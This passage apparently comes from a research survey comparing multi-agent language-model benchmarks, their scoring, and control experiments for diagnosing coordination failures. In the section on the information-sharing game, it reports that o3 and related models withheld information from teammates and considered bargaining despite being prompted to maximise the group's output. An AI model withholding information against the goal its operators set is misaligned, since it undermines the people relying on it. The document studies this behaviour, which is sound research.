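Agents also have to place the blocks in a workable order, and VillagerBench's planner has instructions to place lower blocks before higher ones. If one agent builds the bottom of a wall and another the top, the second has to wait for the first. Giving each agent one side of the wall lets them work in parallel with little coordination.

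Finally, construction makes it easy to give partial credit, since a program can count the correct blocks. In VillagerBench, every correct block raises the score, even if the agents never help each other. Alem, however, gives credit for a building only when it is finished. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 7% of the available construction reward, no other language model earned more than 2%, and the agents trained for a billion steps earned none. Those results don't show whether a team gathered nothing or had all the materials and missed the final joint step.

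## What the benchmarks measure, compared side by side

As with Alem's scores for buildings, similar scores in the other benchmarks can result from very different failures. Their meaning depends on who the partner is, what each player knows and how much a single action covers. The table describes the usual tests.

| Benchmark | Partner | Reward | Information | Communication | Must they collaborate? | One action | Score |
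|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked-AI | Copy, agent from another run, proxy human or person | Shared | Both see everything | None | In one of the five kitchens | One step | Points for soups |
| OvercookedV2 | Copy or agent from another run | Shared | Limited view, and only one cook may see the recipe | Movements, objects, sometimes a button | Usually, to learn the recipe | One step | Points for correct dishes, minus points for wrong ones |
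| Collab-Overcooked | Copy | Shared | Both see the kitchen, one has the recipe | Chat | Yes | Whole operation | Dishes delivered in time, plus process metrics |
| CuisineWorld | None, one model directs every cook | Shared | Everything | None needed | No | Whole operation | Share of orders completed |
| DuoCook | None, one model decides for both cooks | Shared | Picture of the whole kitchen | Shared notebook in some runs | On three of 20 maps | Whole operation | Points for orders |
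| CerealBar | Person | Shared | Leader sees the map, a human follower sees only what is ahead | Written instructions, one way | For all but a few sets | One step | Sets of cards |
| GovSim | Copies, sometimes other models | Individual | Everyone knows the stock and past catches | Group discussion | Most agents must hold back | One month's catch | Survival, catch, efficiency, equality |
| MineCollab | Copies | Shared | Own inventory, with some plans hidden | Chat in pairs | By design, because materials are split | One command or piece of code | Pass or fail, or share of a building |

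An Overcooked-AI game lasts 400 timesteps, so two cooks who block each other in a corridor for 100 of them lose a quarter of the game, even if they divided the work well. Cooks in Collab-Overcooked can't block each other, so a good score there is no evidence that a model can keep out of a partner's way.

When an agent plays with a copy of itself, their shared habits can inflate its score. A human partner can also inflate the score by working around the agent's mistakes. CuisineWorld and DuoCook avoid both effects, but a good score in those games mainly reflects good scheduling.

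A collapse in GovSim can come from greed as well as bad arithmetic. The other games remove the motive for greed by giving all players a shared reward. But an experiment described below suggests that telling language models to pursue a shared goal may not be enough to make them help each other.

### Checking MineCollab's own comparison

White and colleagues compare MINDcraft with seven other platforms in a table covering five properties: multi-turn chat, partial observability, long horizon, embodiment and quantitative evaluation. Only MINDcraft has a tick for all five, but several entries don't match the original studies or the definitions under the table.

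CerealBar has a tick for multi-turn chat, which White and colleagues define as the ability to ask follow-up questions and hold a grounded dialogue. But a CerealBar follower can't write anything, so the leader can send many instructions in a row without the two having a dialogue. The tick for partial observability is right for human followers, although the original trained follower saw the whole map.

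A task has a "long horizon" if it takes more than 20 steps on average. Overcooked and CerealBar are not marked as long-horizon, but both easily qualify if each move counts as a step. An Overcooked-AI game has 400 timesteps, and CerealBar players start with six turns each, which allow up to 90 steps in total. In MineCollab, a single step can be a command that finds a player, walks over and hands over four logs. Counted this way, the crafting games that White and colleagues collected for training averaged 19.2 steps, just below the threshold.

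Counting whole operations in both games would be fairer. One soup in Overcooked-AI takes nine: picking up three onions and putting each in the pot, then picking up a plate, filling it and serving. A game with ten soups takes 90. White and colleagues still have a point, because those 90 are the same nine operations repeated ten times, while a compass or a church requires a longer chain of different steps. The column would be more useful if it measured the length of that chain.

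The table is also inconsistent about embodiment. Overcooked gets a tick but LLM-Coordination, the benchmark from Agashe and colleagues, does not, even though it includes all five Overcooked kitchens. GovSim has no row, although the text lists it as related work. A tick for quantitative evaluation is supposed to mean that researchers can evaluate the tasks for collaboration, but Overcooked's points and MineCollab's pass marks measure whether the team finished the task.

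### When a low score shows a failure to coordinate

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that across the field, a higher success rate doesn't show that agents coordinated better, because any system with enough computing power can raise its rate. It recommends also reporting how much time the agents save by working in parallel and how many of their messages are redundant.

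Such measures describe how a team worked, but they often can't show why it failed. To find out why, researchers have to change one part of the test and rerun it. A low score is good evidence of a coordination failure if the same agents succeed when they don't have to coordinate and everything else stays the same.

Suppose two agents, Ann and Ben, have to bake a cake in Minecraft. Ann has the recipe, the wheat and the egg, while Ben has the milk and the sugar. They run out of time without making the cake. Five controls would help narrow down why they failed.

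| Control | If there is now a cake | If there is still no cake |
|---|---|---|
| One agent has everything and as many actions as the pair had | Splitting the job caused the trouble | The agent can't follow the recipe or use the commands |
| One model controls both characters | Ann and Ben had trouble deciding separately or sharing what they knew | The model may be bad at handovers or at dividing the work |
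| Ann and Ben both see the recipe and each other's inventory | One of them had failed to pass on something the other needed | They may each be waiting for the other to bake |
| A competent script plays Ben and hands over whatever Ann asks for | Ben had failed to respond | Ann asks for the wrong things or can't finish the cake |
| A different model plays Ben | The fault lay with Ben or with this particular pairing | Ann is probably part of the problem |

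Swapping partners is just as useful after a success, because it then works as a cross-play test.

One failed cake could be bad luck, so each condition needs many games. Let A be the success rate of one agent alone, J the rate under joint control, F the rate for separate agents with full information and P the rate for the ordinary pair. Then

A − P = (A − J) + (J − F) + (F − P)

If the rates are 90%, 80%, 70% and 30%, the pair scores 60 percentage points lower than the single agent. Handovers and scheduling account for 10 of those points, deciding separately for another 10, and missing information for 40. These three losses always add up to the total, but they can be attributed to these causes only if each condition changes one thing.

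The benchmarks have used these controls unevenly.

| Control | Benchmarks that used it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | CuisineWorld, VillagerBench, Alem, AgentWorld | AgentWorld's lone agent had far fewer actions than a team |
| One model for all players, compared with separate agents | CuisineWorld, TickingCollabBench | CuisineWorld's separate agents ran on a weaker model, and TickingCollabBench's planner had more information |
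| Full information | MineCollab, for plans and recipes | Inventories stayed private, and the open and hidden plans came from different tasks |
| Scripted partner | Overcooked-AI, CerealBar | One Overcooked script only put tomatoes in pots, and CerealBar's recorded leaders couldn't react |
| Swapped partners | Overcooked-AI, OvercookedV2, Collab-Overcooked, CerealBar, GovSim, Alem | A new partner may also be better or worse at the game |

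None of the benchmarks ran all five conditions on the same tasks. DuoCook has joint control but no version with separate agents, so its scores can't show how much separate control would lower performance. In Overcooked-AI every player has full information, so a lack of information can't explain a low score, though other causes could.

### Simpler tasks with stronger controls

A maze makes some of these comparisons easier because one agent can solve it alone. In *The Collaboration Gap*, two agents each received a text map of the same six-by-six maze with about half of the squares hidden. Together, the maps showed the whole maze, and the agents had to agree on each move. The researchers also tested agents working alone, with either the complete map or both half-maps. The test with both half-maps shows how hard it is to combine the information without a partner.

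The main score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. A pair that stops two squares short of the goal on an eight-square route scores 0.75.

About half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze with the complete map. Around a third did significantly worse with two half-maps, and almost all did worse in a pair than alone. In one failed game, two copies of Grok 3 both used coordinates, but one put the row first and the other the column. The comparison isn't perfect, since a lone agent could plan a whole route and review it, while a pair had to settle each move in conversation. Still, it is much stronger evidence of a coordination problem than a low score for the pair by itself.

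The researchers also paired OpenAI's o3 with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini. The pair averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 spoke first, it defined the coordinates and asked for the missing squares, but when it spoke second, it tended to copy its partner's vaguer style. A single score for a mixed pair can therefore be misleading, as it can in Collab-Overcooked, where the result depends on which model has the recipe.

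*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses scripts to separate a failure to ask from a failure to answer. Ten agents running on the same model play for 20 rounds. Each starts with some of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks that each need four pieces. A public directory shows who has what. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. Sending is free, and the sender keeps a copy. Each agent earns revenue only from its own tasks, but all of them are prompted to maximise the group's total.

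The best strategy is to ask for every missing piece, answer every request and submit at once. A task then takes two rounds, so the group should finish about

10 agents × 2 tasks × (20 / 2) = 200 tasks

A script that played this way averaged 204, because some agents already held pieces from earlier exchanges. The table shows the models' output as a share of the script's.

| Model | No script | Script makes the requests | Script answers the requests |
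|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1-mini did badly in every condition, so it probably had trouble with the task itself. o3 did almost perfectly when a script answered its requests, so it could clearly ask for information and submit tasks, but its groups failed when the agents had to answer each other. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information. o3's private notes support this for that model, since about 39% of them mentioned withholding or bargaining, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Paying the sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information almost tripled o3's output.

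The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when the script made the requests, even though its agents had answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary game. If the script only revealed how willing the agents were to help, better requests shouldn't have lowered output so much. Perhaps the large number of automatic requests changed how the agents behaved, so the script created a new difficulty while removing another.

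Across all eight models, output had almost no correlation with general capability, as measured by users' votes on a public leaderboard (r = 0.16, p = 0.71). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and all of them date from 2025. But o3 and o3-mini show that the more capable of two models isn't always the better teammate.

### Swapped partners in very small games

Hayler and colleagues prefer very small games because complex ones also test other abilities, such as long-range planning in Hanabi and familiarity with enough states in Overcooked. When a team fails at a complex game, it is hard to tell which ability was missing. Each of their small games focuses on one problem, such as arbitrary signals in the cat-and-dog game.

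In Brittle Bridge, for example, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stand on it for more than one turn in a row. One has to wait, but nothing determines which. They lose 1 point per turn and 1,000 if the bridge collapses. The code agents in this test each wrote a program with rules for both players. Gemini 3 Pro's programs averaged −10 when both players followed the same program and −121 when paired with other models' programs, so the lower score came from incompatible programs. DeepSeek V3.2's programs averaged −598 even when paired with themselves. They often couldn't cross the bridge at all, so their low score with other programs (−270) is weak evidence of incompatibility.

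Averages can also hide how reliable a team is. In another game, some pairs earned 10 points in 80% of rounds and nothing in the rest, which gives the same average as always taking a safe 8 points. Hayler and colleagues therefore also report how often coordination broke down completely.

That figure helps explain an apparently bad result. The researchers gave text agents a shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. In the cat-and-dog game, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast then removed the wall every time and always earned 5 points. In a ten-round version, which gives players time to agree on a code, the same instruction lowered GPT-5.2's average from 83 to 50. The agents took the safe option in every round, which cut breakdowns from 16% of games to zero, so the lower score reflects too much caution rather than clashing signals.

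Reasoning effort also affects results. In the cat-and-dog game, Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose only from 6% to 11%. A result at one setting may therefore not show what a model can do at another.

### Separating memory from teamwork

Tools meant to improve teamwork can also make each agent better at its own job. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of memory, the choice of whom to message and a fixed message format. In one task, four to eight agents explore a grid and carry resources to warehouses, and each sees only its immediate surroundings.

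Without memory or messages, teams running on DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 19 out of 100. Memory alone raised this to 50, and adding well-chosen messages in a fixed format raised it to 60, so about three quarters of the improvement came from memory. A lone agent would also benefit from remembering where it had seen resources, so much of the gain from memory may have little to do with teamwork. For Qwen-Plus, memory raised the score from 39 to 53. Letting agents message a random teammate then made no difference, but letting them decide when to write and to whom raised the score to 60.

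Communication mattered more in a scheduling task, where five agents with private calendars had to find a 20-minute slot that suited everyone. Qwen-Plus teams succeeded in 13.5% of cases with free conversation and in 40% when each agent kept a structured record of its free times and the rejected slots. A procedure for proposing slots and voting on them raised this to 63.5%. The main results don't include a test of a single agent that could see all five calendars, so some of the remaining failures could come from misreading a calendar.

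Chu and colleagues call the choice of model decisive, because Qwen-Plus had the highest score in all three of their tasks. In scheduling, however, the best three models were within one percentage point of each other, while the procedure for voting added more than 20 points for each of them. (A different benchmark with the same name, from *MAS-Orchestra* (2026), compares single agents with teams on generated maths problems.)

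### Looking for coordination in the actions

Researchers can also leave the game as it is and measure how much the agents' actions depend on each other. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, the study by Tessera and colleagues that found little use for memory in OvercookedV2, did this for 37 scenarios from several games. One of its measures is

I(A₁; A₂ | O₁, O₂)

Here A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' actions at the same moment, and O₁ and O₂ are their current observations. The measure is zero if knowing one agent's action doesn't help predict the other's once their observations are known. Another measure resembles the one described earlier for OvercookedV2, but uses only what the agents saw and did before that moment.

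In the original Overcooked, the cooks' simultaneous actions depended on each other in all five kitchens, but one cook's past helped predict the other's next action in only two. In OvercookedV2, simultaneous actions depended on each other in nine of the 11 layouts, and one cook's past helped predict the other's next action in all 11. This fits the idea that cooks in the original game often follow a fixed joint routine, while those in the new one respond more to what their partner has done.

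The positive results are weaker evidence than the negative ones. A measure counted as positive if any agent, under any of the training methods, exceeded the average for randomly shuffled actions, which is a low bar. The measures also describe particular trained agents, so better agents might behave differently in the same kitchen. Dependence isn't the same as good teamwork either, since two cooks who always get in each other's way also depend on each other.

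### What simple tasks leave out

Hayler and colleagues say success in their games is necessary but not sufficient for real-world coordination. They also recommend Overcooked for future tests, because its players can adapt to each other during a game. There is some evidence that failures in small games carry over to larger ones. In a reduced version of Hanabi, most of the text agents' failures came from assuming a convention that the partner didn't share, as in the cat-and-dog game. For example, one player took a hint to mean that every card it pointed to was safe to play, but the partner hadn't meant that.

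*The Collaboration Gap* suggests that the drop in performance could be larger in realistic tasks than in mazes, but this is a conjecture. More complex tasks could also give agents more chances to notice and correct misunderstandings.

The simple tasks leave out much of what makes cooking and construction tasks difficult. Agents in the information-sharing game never have to carry anything across a room, and the maze doesn't change while two agents discuss it. Brittle Bridge involves space, but a good plan takes only about ten turns. An agent could do well in all of these and still block a corridor, deliver an onion too late or use up the iron that a teammate needs 200 steps later. Slow decisions don't matter in these games because play pauses until each agent acts, whereas slow responses were the main problem in TickingCollabBench's real-time games.
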